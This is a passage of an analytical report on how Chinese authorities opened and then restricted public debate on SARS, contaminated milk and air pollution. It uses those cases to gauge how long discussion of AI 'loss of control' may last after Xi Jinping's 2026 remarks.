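# How Earlier Officially Opened Debates in China Ended, and What They Suggest for Discussion of AI Loss of Control

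## How public debates are opened and closed in China

The Chinese Communist Party controls what newspapers, broadcasters and websites in China may publish, but its control is uneven and changes over time. Discussion of epidemics, unsafe food and polluted air has in each case gone from near silence to open argument, often after someone in authority signalled that people could talk, and then partly back towards silence. An *opening* is an official act or statement after which people discuss a sensitive subject more freely. A *restriction* is a propaganda order, wave of deletions, search block or arrest that later narrows the debate.

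In 2026 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, spoke publicly of preventing the "loss of control" (失控) of artificial intelligence, which gave the subject official standing. Strictly, the term means the risk that an AI system acts outside effective human control, but Chinese officials also use it more loosely. Earlier officially opened debates are the best available evidence of how long experts, journalists and ordinary users in China will be able to argue about the subject, and which parts of the argument will stay off limits. Interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of how public debates in China are opened and closed.

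### Who decides

Several Party and state bodies share the work of censorship. The Party's Central Committee, with Xi as its "core", is at the top, and two smaller bodies make policy for it: a leading group for propaganda under Cai Qi, a close associate of Xi, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study for an advisory commission of the US Congress, describes the two bureaucracies that carry out the policy. The Propaganda Department oversees newspapers, film, radio and television. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the chief role online, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the physical network and the Ministry of Public Security investigates and prosecutes forbidden speech.

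The CAC is a Party body, although it issues rules, licences and fines as a government regulator would. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that Chinese official documents call it one institution with two nameplates, the other being that of the office serving Xi's commission. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The CAC publishes neither a budget nor a full account of its structure, and by August 2022 nobody had reported a meeting of the commission above it, so outsiders mostly have to infer its reasoning from what gets censored.

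Party committees in provinces, cities and counties turn the centre's general guidance into their own plans. Green and colleagues estimate that the propaganda department of an average county, with half a million people, has ten to fifty staff. In poorer places, employees do the monitoring alongside other jobs. Central guidance treats deletion as a last resort, but local officials often use it first because they fear unrest and want promotion.

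Companies do most of the daily work of censorship. Chinese law makes internet firms liable for what their users post, so the firms run their own filters and moderation teams. In 2018 the authorities shut down Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, and the company's founder had to apologise publicly for lax supervision of content. Such penalties give firms good reason to delete more than the authorities ask for, so when posts disappear, a company may have removed them out of caution rather than on government orders.

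### How an order reaches a website

A *propaganda directive* is an instruction from propaganda or internet authorities that tells media and platforms what to publish, play down or delete. How these directives reached Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, is unusually well documented because a former employee of its censorship department leaked the department's logs for April 2011 to late 2014 to the Committee to Protect Journalists. According to China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, which excerpts the committee's findings, government agencies sent orders over the messaging apps QQ and WeChat to a government relations specialist at Sina, Weibo's parent company. The specialist passed them to managers, who wrote them up for each shift of a team of about 150. Some orders specified an account to remove or a post to delete. Others were vague because the specialist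 had brought them back from official meetings held to study the "spirit" of larger meetings. The former employee recalled that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) outranked everyone else, but that even the Ministry of Agriculture could have posts taken down.

A larger leak shows what platforms must report back to regulators. Radio Free Asia's *乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节* (2026) describes 718 orders that regulators sent to the video platform LeTV between March 2017 and March 2020. LeTV had to count "deletions" (items already online) separately from "filtered" items, which its staff or software had stopped before publication. For some subjects, it also had to supply totals by category, sample posts, details about the users who posted them, and screenshots. These reports also give regulators a running measure of what people are saying and who is saying it. A former platform employee told Radio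 Free Asia that companies turn each demand into keywords, standards for human reviewers or a special clean-up task.

Many orders stop well short of a ban. ChinaFile's *Censoring the News Before It Happens* (2013) gives the example of an order to run the story of a deputy mayor's embezzlement without comment boxes. In March 2020 officials allowed brief factual reports on flights bringing Chinese citizens home from Iran but forbade the word "evacuate". Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2018) analysed the directives leaked in 2017 and found that nearly a third were meant to play down a story. One required websites to move news of abuse at a Shanghai daycare centre past their third page. Readers seldom notice such handling, and Freedom House judges it less likely than deletion to cause resentment. Such handling also makes it hard for outsiders to see when a restriction begins.

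### What leaked orders can prove

China Digital Times, a Californian website that has collected leaked directives since 2011, warns that their published wording may be inexact because officials sometimes give orders orally. The warning, which appears for instance in *Minitrue Diary, March 3, 2020* (2020), adds that the date may be that of the leak and that some orders apply only to one region or sector. The site also often withholds the issuing body's name to protect whoever leaked the directive, as it did with one from March 2015 (China Digital Times, 2015), so readers cannot tell how high the order came from. However, it has checked directives against official Chinese media to see whether editors carried them out.

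The leaked directives are a selective sample, which is a worse problem than their wording. Freedom House counted 341 leaked directives for 2013 and 2014 together, 81 for 2015, 95 for 2016 and 43 for 2017. Xiao Qiang, the founder of China Digital Times, doubts that the authorities were issuing fewer; his sources said that sharing them had become far more dangerous. Leakers also choose which directives to share. Health and safety accounted for 15 of the 43 directives from 2017, which may reflect what the censors feared most or what leakers thought was worth the risk. If the second explanation is right, the record on a technical subject like AI will never be as full as the record on epidemics and unsafe food.

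Bulk leaks are less affected by this problem because each shows a stream of orders arriving at one place, without a whistle-blower picking out the striking ones. One such leak is the LeTV archive. Another, which ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor* draws on, holds more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files from CAC offices in Hangzhou. Still, one company and one city give only a limited view of the country.

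Orders are also not always obeyed. In 2017 officials had to send a third instruction about Guo Wengui, an exiled billionaire who was accusing Party leaders of corruption, apparently because some recipients had ignored the first two. A leaked directive is therefore decent evidence that somebody tried to narrow a debate at about that time, but the lack of one is little evidence that nobody did.

### Why the Party permits criticism

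The government could forbid complaint altogether, but Green and colleagues argue that the Party considers total control neither necessary nor desirable. They say censors often let people discuss corruption and mismanagement by local governments while protecting senior leaders and one-party rule. The central government relies on local officials for information about local failures, which those officials have strong motives to hide. Critical reporting gives it another source and helps keep the blame on local officials.

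*Public opinion supervision* (舆论监督) is the Party's term for critical reporting that it accepts as a check on lower officials and companies. Its best-known champion was Zhu Rongji, premier in the late 1990s. In October 1998, Zhu visited *Focus*, an investigative programme on state television, called it a mirror for the government, and asked whether 51 percent positive news might be enough (China Media Project, 2016). Green and colleagues report that propaganda officials have made a similar argument, complaining that local "hiding, delaying, and covering up" of grievances tends to cause the crises it is meant to prevent.

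Media supervision of officials in China usually targets lower levels of government. Cheung (2011), in *Public opinion supervision*, examined coverage of a housing project that involved some 7,000 people in Jiahe, a small county in Hunan province. County officials had bent the law and harassed residents. Another case study, *Alliance and Tactics among Government, Media Organizations and Journalists*, attributes the growth of such reporting to strategic alliances between government bodies and media, in which each party weighs its own gains and losses. Reporters in these alliances depend on official backing, which can end if their backers lose interest.

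The counterweight to supervision is *public opinion guidance* (舆论导向), the Party's term for steering what media and the public say. Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion* traces it to the spring of 1989. On 6 May, with students protesting in Beijing, the general secretary Zhao Ziyang told propaganda officials to "open things up just a bit". Large newspapers and broadcasters in the capital then constantly reported the students' wishes. After the crackdown of 4 June, the Party blamed that openness for spreading the unrest, and "correct guidance" became a standing duty of the press. Supervision continued, but it was subordinate to guidance. In a 1994 speech quoted by Bandurski, Zhao's successor, Jiang Zemin, said that supervision should help the Party and government solve real problems and safeguard social stability.

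The balance between media supervision and positive propaganda had shifted before. In April 1950 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, told newspapers to criticise officials freely, without prior approval. The Central Committee withdrew that freedom in July 1954. In February 2016 Xi declared that supervision and positive propaganda "are unified", which China Media Project read as the end of critical reporting as policy and a return to 1954. The figures partly support that reading. By one count that Freedom House cites, China had 175 investigative journalists in 2017, down 58 percent from 2011. But investigative reporting was still behind five of the ten biggest society stories of 2017 on a list by the search engine Baidu, and supervision still worked against targets such as daycare centres and debt collectors.

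### The system in 2025 and 2026

On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on what officials call governance of the online ecosystem. Law professor Shi Jianzhong lectured, the members discussed, and Xi gave instructions. According to the official account, translated in CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, Xi called for unified leadership by the Central Committee, more "forward-looking" and precise governance, and closer guidance of platforms, news accounts run by individuals ("self-media") and agencies that manage influencers. A year later Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, wrote about the session in the Party journal *Qiushi*. His article, translated in Cowhig's *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that if the Party cannot pass the test of the internet, it cannot pass the test of staying in power.

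The Politburo study session on strengthening internet governance dealt with AI mainly as a tool. Bishop (2025), in *Hong Kong fire; Politburo study session on strengthening Internet governance*, notes that Xi called AI a "support condition" for governance, which officials should use to understand public opinion and to act before trouble spreads. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that Xi sees AI more as an aid to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. People in China who argue about the dangers of AI are thus discussing a technology that the leadership expects to use to monitor such discussions.

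Chinese platforms already use AI to censor discussion. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how software scans text, pictures and video in real time and blocks or flags what looks sensitive, while human reviewers decide the unclear cases. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply and then collapsed, and one WeChat user found that a private joke about immortality sent to a colleague had never arrived.

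Law also describes a weakness in automated censorship that researchers call the authoritarian data problem. Filters are trained on examples of forbidden speech, but the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples people produce, and those who still speak invent puns and code words that were not in the training data. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who openly hopes this gap will help dissidents, which is a reason to discount his optimism. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it matters most for new subjects. Nobody has yet built up a stock of deleted posts about AI loss of control, so people, rather than software, will probably have to set the first limits on that debate.

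Zhuang reports more than 60 special campaigns between 2021 and 2025, with 828 million items removed and action taken against 170 million accounts. He counts everything "illegal and undesirable", so the totals do not separate out political argument. Rules for content creators followed in June 2026 and ban 11 kinds of online activity. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reports that police punished two users around the same time for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings. Ordinary users can therefore be punished for joking about even the lowest-level officials, who are the natural target of supervision.

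### Three kinds of opening

Openings differ in who stands behind them, and this probably affects how they end.

The top leader can open a debate with a single sentence. Officials at every level then learn that the subject is safe to mention, and a county propaganda office would be rash to delete the leader's own words. But the statement also fixes an approved wording, and anyone who goes beyond it does so without that protection. Such an opening can also end badly. The one Zhao Ziyang made with a remark in May 1989 lasted less than a month and became part of the case against him. Zhao held the highest Party post, but Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful figure. Xi Jinping has both the post and the power, so the precedent fits him only loosely.

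A ministry or a state outlet can open a subject to public debate by releasing data or running an investigation. It can protect that debate about as far as its authority extends, but rival offices may not want the subject discussed. State funding also gives news outlets little protection. In at least five leaked directives from 2017, officials ordered the removal of stories first reported by *The Paper*, a state-funded news site in Shanghai.

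The authorities may also leave up a criticism published by an outsider, such as a scholar, doctor or film-maker. Since no official has promised anything, none has to retract anything when the authorities stop tolerating such criticism. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019. She later warned that a planned national online identity system would expand state control over citizens' lives. According to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

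There is no reason to expect censors' tolerance and a leader's endorsement to predict the same outcome. The fate of a film that censors tolerated for a week is weak evidence about a subject the general secretary has raised himself. Even a leader's endorsement may do nothing to help an outsider who takes it as an invitation to join the debate.

### Durability and limits

This report compares the cases on two measures. *Durability* is the time between a debate's opening and the first known restriction, and whether people can still discuss the subject a year after the opening. *Limits* are the speakers, targets and demands that stay excluded while the debate is permitted.

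An invented example shows how they work. On 1 March a minister says that rivers near chemical plants are unsafe, and newspapers begin printing water tests. On 20 May a leaked directive tells websites to stop publishing tests by volunteers. The first part of durability is 80 days. The following March people still write about dirty rivers, so the subject has survived its first year. As for limits, state laboratories may speak and volunteers may not; readers may blame the factory and the county, but the ministry escapes; and a demand for fines stays online while a call to gather at the factory gate vanishes within the hour. (Researchers who have tested the censors have paid special attention to posts of that last sort.)

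On these measures, a debate can last for years but remain very narrow, or range widely but end within a week. The measures also rely on known restrictions, and leaks became much rarer after 2014, so the first restriction on a recent debate may have gone unrecorded. A recent opening can therefore look more durable than an older one merely because fewer people dared to leak the orders.

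## 2003 to 2010: SARS and contaminated milk

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new viral pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002 and killed 349 people in mainland China before the outbreak ended in July 2003. In 2008, infant formula containing an industrial chemical killed six babies and made about 300,000 ill. Officials concealed SARS while preparing for a change of government in 2003, and the contaminated formula while preparing for the Beijing Olympics in 2008. In both cases the central leadership eventually let the press report the danger, but within weeks the authorities were restricting what it could report.

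### Silence in Guangdong and Beijing

Under the secrecy rules then in force, an outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or reporter who disclosed one earlier could be prosecuted. Secrecy also slowed officials, according to Yanzhong Huang's chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). On 27 January 2003 investigators sent Guangdong's health bureau a report marked "top secret", and for three days nobody authorised to open it was available. Because of that marking, the province could not discuss the disease with other provinces or with Hong Kong, where it soon broke out.

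On 8 February people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began forwarding a text message about a "fatal flu", and by one newspaper's count they sent it 40 million times that day. On 11 February health officials admitted to 305 cases and five deaths, and some Guangdong newspapers began to question how the government was handling the outbreak. Zeitlin, in *SARS and the Chinese Media*, links this brief opening to a split among officials. The province's Party secretary, Zhang Dejiang, wanted a blackout. The governor was an ally of Hu Jintao, the Party's new general secretary, and gave one paper permission to publish. Hu reportedly gave a private order that Guangdong's media be allowed to cover the disease, but Zhang's propaganda bureau reimposed the ban on 23 February.

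Beijing then restricted reporting as well. Propaganda officials banned all negative news, including news of SARS, before the legislature met in March to make Hu president, according to *Attacks on the Press 2003*, a review by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). When the World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first global warning on 15 March, they told Chinese media not to report that either.

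### The surgeon's letter

Jiang Yanyong was a semi-retired surgeon at No. 301, the army's main hospital in Beijing. On 3 April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a press conference that the city had had 12 cases of SARS and three deaths. But Jiang wrote to China Central Television and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster, that a single military hospital had 60 patients. Neither station used the letter, but it leaked to the American magazine *Time*, which posted it on its website on 8 or 9 April. In *Time*'s article *Beijing's SARS Attack*, Jiang said that medical staff at military hospitals had learned of the danger in early March and had been told not to publicise it during the legislative session.

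The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, and the Ministry of Health had no authority over them. Mulvenon's *The Crucible of Tragedy* cites a newspaper report that doctors at one army hospital moved 40 patients into a hotel on 15 April so that visiting WHO inspectors would not find them. VOA's *China Not Reporting All SARS Cases, Charges WHO* (2003) reported that one of the inspectors guessed the next day that the city had 100 to 200 SARS cases, when the official figure was 37.

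On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, warned officials against covering up cases. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's case count to 339, and the leadership dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, Meng Xuenong. Foreign reporters had heard that morning that the two men would be at the press conference. Another 109 cases followed the next day, according to WHO's *Update on China* (2003).

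Jiang's letter probably did more to force the leaders to act than to inform them. Premier Wen Jiabao complained on 7 April, before *Time* published anything, that the military was not reporting its cases. The WHO had advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong, and foreign investors were watching. It also mattered who gave the order. The State Council, China's cabinet, had discussed SARS on 2 April with little effect on lower officials, but the whole system mobilised after the Standing Committee spoke. In his chapter for the Institute of Medicine, Huang attributes this to the Party's ability to signal its priorities to the government loudly and clearly.

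### What the press could print

State media now published daily case numbers for each province. *Caijing*, a business magazine whose editor, Hu Shuli, had put three teams of reporters on the story, published its SARS issue on the day of the dismissals. *China Youth Daily* compared suppressing such news to holding down the lid of a pressure cooker. The press also became bolder on other subjects. Newspapers protested when officials in the north-eastern city of Haicheng hid the poisoning of some 3,000 schoolchildren, and on 2 May the state news agency disclosed that 70 sailors had died in a submarine. On 25 April *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Guangzhou tabloid, reported that a young graphic designer, Sun Zhigang, had been beaten to death in a detention centre for people without residence papers. Within two months the government abolished the centres. China Media Project recalls talk of a "media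 spring".

This freedom was limited from the start. *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, by the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), found that the Chinese press criticised only local officials and "the media", and portrayed the central government as the people's rescuer. No newspaper could say that censorship had helped the virus spread. On 23 April, three days after the government admitted to hundreds of cases in Beijing, *People's Daily* reported that a person there had been arrested for sending messages about an unknown disease in the city, on the stated grounds that Beijing had never had any such illness.

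On 25 April, Li Changchun, the Politburo member in charge of propaganda, told a meeting that the country needed to enhance its "great national spirit". Coverage soon filled with stories of self-sacrificing doctors and a "people's war" against the virus. Fewsmith, in *China's Response to SARS*, points out that the theme suited both camps in the leadership. Hu could go on publishing honest figures, those who feared unrest got a show of unity, and editors who departed from the new line now looked unpatriotic. The first known narrowing of the debate came within five days of the dismissals.

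Heavier measures followed. By the end of April the authorities had put a former Guangdong propaganda official in charge of *Southern Weekend*, the country's best-known investigative paper. In June they closed *Beijing Xinbao*, which had called the legislature one of China's "disgusting things" and had earlier been reprimanded for overplaying the dismissals. They also kept *Caijing*'s issue of 20 June off the newsstands. The CECC links that seizure to the magazine's coverage of SARS, but Clark, writing that summer, attributes it to a cover story about a corruption scandal in Shanghai. If Clark is right, the censors were punishing the magazine for taking its new confidence into a more dangerous subject. The July order was less ambiguous, because in it the Propaganda Department told at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss how the government had handled SARS. Experts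 who had been free to explain the disease could not assess the response on that station, even though the epidemic was over.

Observers disagreed about why the leadership had allowed more open reporting. Zeitlin thought it had done so to win consent for harsh quarantine measures, then restricted the press again once the measures had worked. A sacked editor told him the opening was a political trick. Hu Shuli objected that Western accounts focused only on censorship and ignored journalists who had sought out the truth and warned the public. The timing supports Zeitlin's view, since the heaviest restrictions came as cases fell. But his view doesn't explain the Sun Zhigang report, which wasn't needed for any public health campaign and led to a change in the law.

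Hu Jintao's position may also have shortened the opening. His predecessor, Jiang Zemin, still commanded the armed forces and had allies throughout the leadership. Jiang first spoke about SARS on 26 April, when case numbers were still climbing, and said that China had achieved "obvious results" in controlling it.

### The surgeon and the editors afterwards

Hong Kong media reported in 2003 that the army was watching Jiang Yanyong's movements and had forbidden him to speak to journalists without permission from his hospital's propaganda office. Official media ignored him until June, when *Beijing Weekly* put him on its cover. In 2004 he wrote to the leadership asking it to reassess the crackdown of 1989, whose wounded he had treated, and the military detained him for several weeks. Feng (2023), in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91*, says the state kept him under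 surveillance for the rest of his life. When he died, censors removed the news and even his name, according to AP's *Chinese SARS whistleblower Jiang Yanyong dies at 91*. The 2004 letter was probably the reason for most of this severity, but the 2003 restrictions came before it, and their only apparent cause was that he had told foreigners the truth about SARS.

*Southern Metropolis Daily* tested how openly SARS could still be discussed. In December 2003 it reported a suspected new case in Guangzhou, the first since the epidemic had ended, and on 5 January 2004 the government confirmed a new case in the province. The next day, according to CPJ's *Journalists' sentences reduced*, security officials questioned the paper's editor-in-chief, Cheng Yizhong, for eight hours about its finances. They arrested its general manager, Yu Huafeng, and a former editor, Li Minying, the following week. On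 19 March a Guangzhou court convicted both men in a corruption case, and police seized Cheng at about 3 a.m. while he was visiting Sichuan. Li was sentenced to 11 years, according to CPJ's *Two editors sentenced to lengthy prison terms* (2004).

A court later cut Yu's sentence to eight years and Li's to six. Cheng went free after five months, and the Party expelled him. Li left prison in 2007 and Yu in February 2008, according to CPJ's *Falling Short* (2008).

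The Committee to Protect Journalists thought the charges were punishment partly for the reporting on SARS and partly for the Sun Zhigang story. The *Washington Post*'s Philip Pan, interviewed for On the Media's *China Crisis*, put more weight on the Sun story, since it had probably ended the careers of several local leaders. He explained that the charges concerned money because the Party was divided over the role of the press, so a local official could not easily order a Party newspaper to shut and had to find an excuse. That took eight months, and a search for censorship orders alone would have missed the case.

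### What lasted

SARS remained a permitted subject. Ten years later, *China Newsweekly* ran a cover story, which China Media Project translated, describing the early response as chaos. The magazine's experts mostly praised the reforms that followed.

Those reforms were substantial. In the 1990s provincial health officials had brought their disease counts to a national meeting once a year. In April 2003 the acting health minister had to spend a week checking with each of Beijing's 175 hospitals to get a figure for the capital. The government then built an internet-based system through which hospitals report suspected cases directly to the national disease control centre and the ministry. Regulations of May 2003 required officials to report health emergencies promptly and truthfully, and 24 provinces had set up emergency health offices by the end of 2005. The Regulations on Open Government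 Information, in force from May 2008, went further on paper by requiring governments at every level to publish certain information without waiting for a request, including the results of food and product inspections.

Nearly all of this improved the flow of information upwards. In the same month as the emergency regulations, several local governments threatened internet users with prosecution for spreading rumours about SARS, and the Ministry of Public Security counted 107 investigations into such messages. The new rules required officials to report but gave the public no matching right to be told. Huang's chapter for the Institute of Medicine also notes that the leadership now held local officials personally responsible for cases in their area, which gave them one more reason to lie. His 2020 paper, *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found better disease surveillance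 but a similar early cover-up.

### How melamine passes for protein

Dairies test raw milk for protein, partly to catch suppliers who have watered it down. The standard test at the time measured nitrogen, which makes up about 16 percent of milk protein by weight, and multiplied the result by 6.38 to estimate protein. Melamine, a chemical used in plastics and laminates, contains no protein but is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it registers as roughly 4.3 grams of protein (0.67 × 6.38).

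If a supplier replaces a fifth of a litre of milk with water, the protein content falls from, say, 30 grams to 24, and a protein test would expose the fraud. Adding about 1.4 grams of melamine brings the reading back to 30. Adults who drink the milk occasionally may notice nothing, but babies who live on formula take in melamine every few hours, and it forms crystals and stones in their kidneys.

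A commentary that China Digital Times carried in September 2008 argued that people in the dairy trade understood the link between nitrogen and melamine well, and that Sanlu itself might have added the melamine.

### Why reporters could not publish before the Olympics

Sanlu, based in Shijiazhuang, was one of China's largest dairy companies. In late July 2008 He Feng, a reporter at *Southern Weekend*, began looking into reports of infants who had fallen ill after drinking its formula. According to Bandurski, the paper never ran the story, and readers learned of it only in September, when Fu Jianfeng, one of the paper's editors, described the episode on his blog. The Beijing Olympics were to open on 8 August, and The Australian (2008) reported that the Propaganda Department had sent all Chinese media a 21-part instruction to keep the mood positive. Its eighth clause barred coverage of all food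 safety issues. A few local outlets had already reported on sick babies in July, but nobody followed up on their reports.

The instruction seems to have been a general order for the Olympic period, like the ban on negative news before the legislature met in 2003. It was probably not written with Sanlu in mind, but it covered the contaminated milk too. Officials in Shijiazhuang also had their own reasons to keep quiet, since local officials commonly shield large employers, whose jobs and tax revenue help their careers. The city's officials learned about the contamination a week before the opening ceremony, according to the Taipei Times (2008), which cited the head of Fonterra, the New Zealand co-operative that owned 43 percent of Sanlu. They told the provincial government five weeks later. Newspapers might have alerted the central government, but it had barred them from reporting such news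 that summer.

The media could still publish good news about Sanlu. China Media Project later pointed out that in early August, scores of newspapers and websites announced that the company had been named one of the brands that had changed Chinese lives over thirty years. State television was one of the campaign's partners.

### The weeks after Sanlu was named

On 11 September Jian Guangzhou of the *Oriental Morning Post*, a Shanghai newspaper, named Sanlu in print, and the company recalled its formula the same day. In a blog post that Global Voices' *China* (2008) summarised, he wrote that earlier reports had described the sick babies without identifying the brand, so parents couldn't tell which formula to throw out. It probably helped that he worked in Shanghai, where Shijiazhuang's officials had no say over the press.

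The central government then took control of the public account, saying it had learned of the problem only that month and blaming greedy companies and local officials for hiding it. Tests found melamine in the products of 22 dairies. By late September 2008 the known toll had reached 53,000 sick children and four deaths, and it kept rising. The head of the national quality inspection agency resigned on 22 September, and in January 2009 a court sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life imprisonment.

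For a few weeks newspapers covered the scandal energetically. The more outspoken ones used it to argue about public rights and whether governments answer for their failures. They exploited the gap between central and local authorities by criticizing local ones, which were easier targets. A column in a Hunan newspaper, which China Media Project picked out as one of the best, criticized journalism itself and compared the money companies spend on buying good coverage to melamine in milk. The press could accuse itself of taking bribes, but it could not mention the order that had kept the story out of print. "The media" had also been a permitted culprit in 2003, again because blaming reporters is safe as long as nobody asks who instructs them.

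The exact date of the first restriction is unknown. By the end of September, less than three weeks after Jian's article, The Australian described coverage as still constrained by Party controls. According to Common Dreams (2010), state media were still covering the subject in January 2010, sixteen months after the recall, when they reported a new case of contaminated milk products and the claim that officials had waited almost a year to warn the public.

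China's first Food Safety Law took effect on 1 June 2009. It ended inspection exemptions for trusted companies, which had included Sanlu, and let consumers claim ten times the price of substandard food. Article 8 required the news media to carry out "public opinion supervision" of violations, which gave critical reporting on food companies a legal basis. Under Article 82, however, only the health authorities could make announcements about major food safety incidents or issue risk warnings. A newspaper could therefore expose a factory's violations and still get into trouble for telling the public how dangerous its products were.

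### The father who organised

Zhao Lianhai, a Beijing father whose son had fallen ill after drinking contaminated formula, set up a website called Home for Kidney Stone Babies. Parents used it to compare diagnoses and press for treatment and compensation. Police detained him in November 2009. A year later a Beijing court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for "provoking quarrels and making trouble". The evidence included a gathering of about a dozen parents in a restaurant, a placard he held up outside a courthouse, and interviews he gave to journalists. The authorities released him on medical parole within weeks.

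His case has become the standard example of a rule that officially opening a subject to debate protects discussion of it, but not the people who organise around it. The dates support this well, since the country's best-known campaigner on contaminated milk was in custody while state media were reporting the new contamination of January 2010. He had not challenged the official account, since officials agreed that Sanlu's formula had poisoned his son. But he had built a network of families who could act together without the Party.

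Still, Zhao is only one organiser, and SARS does not supply a second, because independent groups played almost no part in that crisis. He also campaigned for about a year before his arrest, so the police either tolerated him for a time or expected lesser pressure to work. The rule also leaves out too many people. Jiang Yanyong, the editors of *Southern Metropolis Daily* and the people whom police investigated for passing on text messages had not organised anything. Most of them had put out information about a danger before officials were ready to release it. An official opening seems to have protected people who commented on facts the government had already announced, but much less reliably those who found new ones.

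Jian Guangzhou does not fit this wider version well, because he found a new fact and kept his job. But he published after the Games, about a company in another province, and the recall vindicated him within hours. Most reporters cannot count on that much luck. When he left journalism in 2012, he wrote in a farewell message, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Milk Scandal Reporter Quits*, that his ideal was dead.

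## 2011 to 2014: Air pollution becomes a permitted subject

Everyone in Beijing could see the smog, so officials could not hide it as they had, for a time, hidden SARS and the melamine in milk. They could control only what people called it and who measured it. As late as 2011, according to Columbia Journalism Review, the city government restricted the data it collected and described the haze as fog or, at worst, mild pollution. State media had orders to publish nothing about it. By March 2014 the premier had declared war on pollution, and the press had been discussing the smog fairly freely for more than a year, far longer than its freedom had lasted during SARS in 2003.

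### Why two readings of the same air disagreed

PM2.5 means airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. They can consist of sulphates, metals, carbon or dust. Chimneys and exhaust pipes emit some directly, and others form when gases react in the air. The particles are small enough to enter the bloodstream, and they raise the risk of heart attacks, lung cancer and early death. *Disruptive Events of Environmental Pollution as a Transformative Force* (Schwabe, 2016) cites a comparison of Chinese cities north and south of the Huai river. Only the northern cities had coal-fired central heating, and people there lived 5.5 years less on average, mainly because of heart and lung disease.

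Much of Beijing's PM2.5 comes from outside the city. When the wind blows from the south for several days, particles from the steel towns of Hebei province cross the plain and collect against the mountains around the capital.

China's official Air Pollution Index did not score PM2.5 separately. It covered particles up to 10 micrometres across (PM10), sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide. In 2008 the US embassy put a monitor on its roof and began posting hourly PM2.5 readings on Twitter. Both sources could be accurate and still disagree. Suppose a cubic metre of air holds, averaged over a day, 140 micrograms of PM10, of which 90 are PM2.5. The Chinese index would give this air a score of about 95, or "good". The American index, which scores PM2.5 separately, would put it above 150, or "unhealthy".

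Beijing's official index averaged 78.5 in 2012, which counted as "good", while the embassy's annual averages from 2009 to 2013 were between 151 and 166. In 2006 the authorities had also dropped monitoring stations in especially polluted districts from the published readings and added stations in cleaner places outside the city, which reduced the number of officially polluted days.

In 2009 Chinese foreign ministry officials complained to American diplomats that the US embassy's air quality readings were causing "confusion" and undesirable "social consequences", according to a leaked US cable. Zhou Rong wrote on the environmental website Dialogue Earth that China's criticism of the readings might be technically sound, presumably because one rooftop cannot represent a whole city, but that it would not regain public confidence. In research summarised in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *China,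 information and air pollution*, Tim Swanson and Chiara Ravetti argue that the government also had an economic reason to play down pollution, because reassuring figures kept people content to work in polluted cities. They found that households relying only on state media did less to protect themselves.

After 2008 people had a pollution figure to argue about, which was a bigger change than any in the air itself. Schwabe's data show that Beijing's pollution had stayed at roughly the same level since the early 2000s, with one or two long spells of severe smog in most years, so worse air cannot explain the opening by itself.

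### From an online vote to a "war on pollution"

In 2011 the embassy's readings exceeded the top of its scale, and Weibo users demanded that the government publish its own PM2.5 figures. Pan Shiyi, a well-known property developer, helped organise an informal online vote for stricter standards. Fedorenko and Sun studied the campaign in *Microblogging-Based Civic Participation on Environment in China* and found that Weibo widened activists' networks by bringing in public figures and government agencies. They also thought the campaign's framing was critical to its success, because it tied air pollution to health and gave the government credit for its efforts.

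The authorities gave way quickly. Beijing began reporting PM2.5 in January 2012, and within about two months the State Council adopted the first national air standard to include it. The state news agency Xinhua praised a "stirring campaign" and a "satisfying response", as the environmental writer Sam Geall recalled in a ChinaFile (2015) discussion.

A national monitoring network came next. By 31 December 2012, according to VoxChina, 74 major cities were posting real-time readings. On 12 January 2013, pollution in Beijing reached severe levels, and the city issued its first orange alert, still officially a warning about fog. Reason's *Chinese State Media Targets Air Pollution With Frenzy of Western Counterparts* described "a flood of muscular criticism" from the state-run press.

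Official statements that week contradicted one another. Freedom House reported that *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, urged the government on 14 January to "publish the facts" instead of "guiding public opinion". This was remarkable for a Party newspaper, since guiding public opinion was the press's own duty. Dialogue Earth noted that other officials insisted 14 years of work had brought "evident improvement" in Beijing's air. The old index, if trusted, supported them, as its annual average had fallen from 113.7 in 2001 to 78.5 in 2012. On Weibo, a film director joked that the greatest distance in the world was between two people standing side by side on a Beijing street, unable to see each other.

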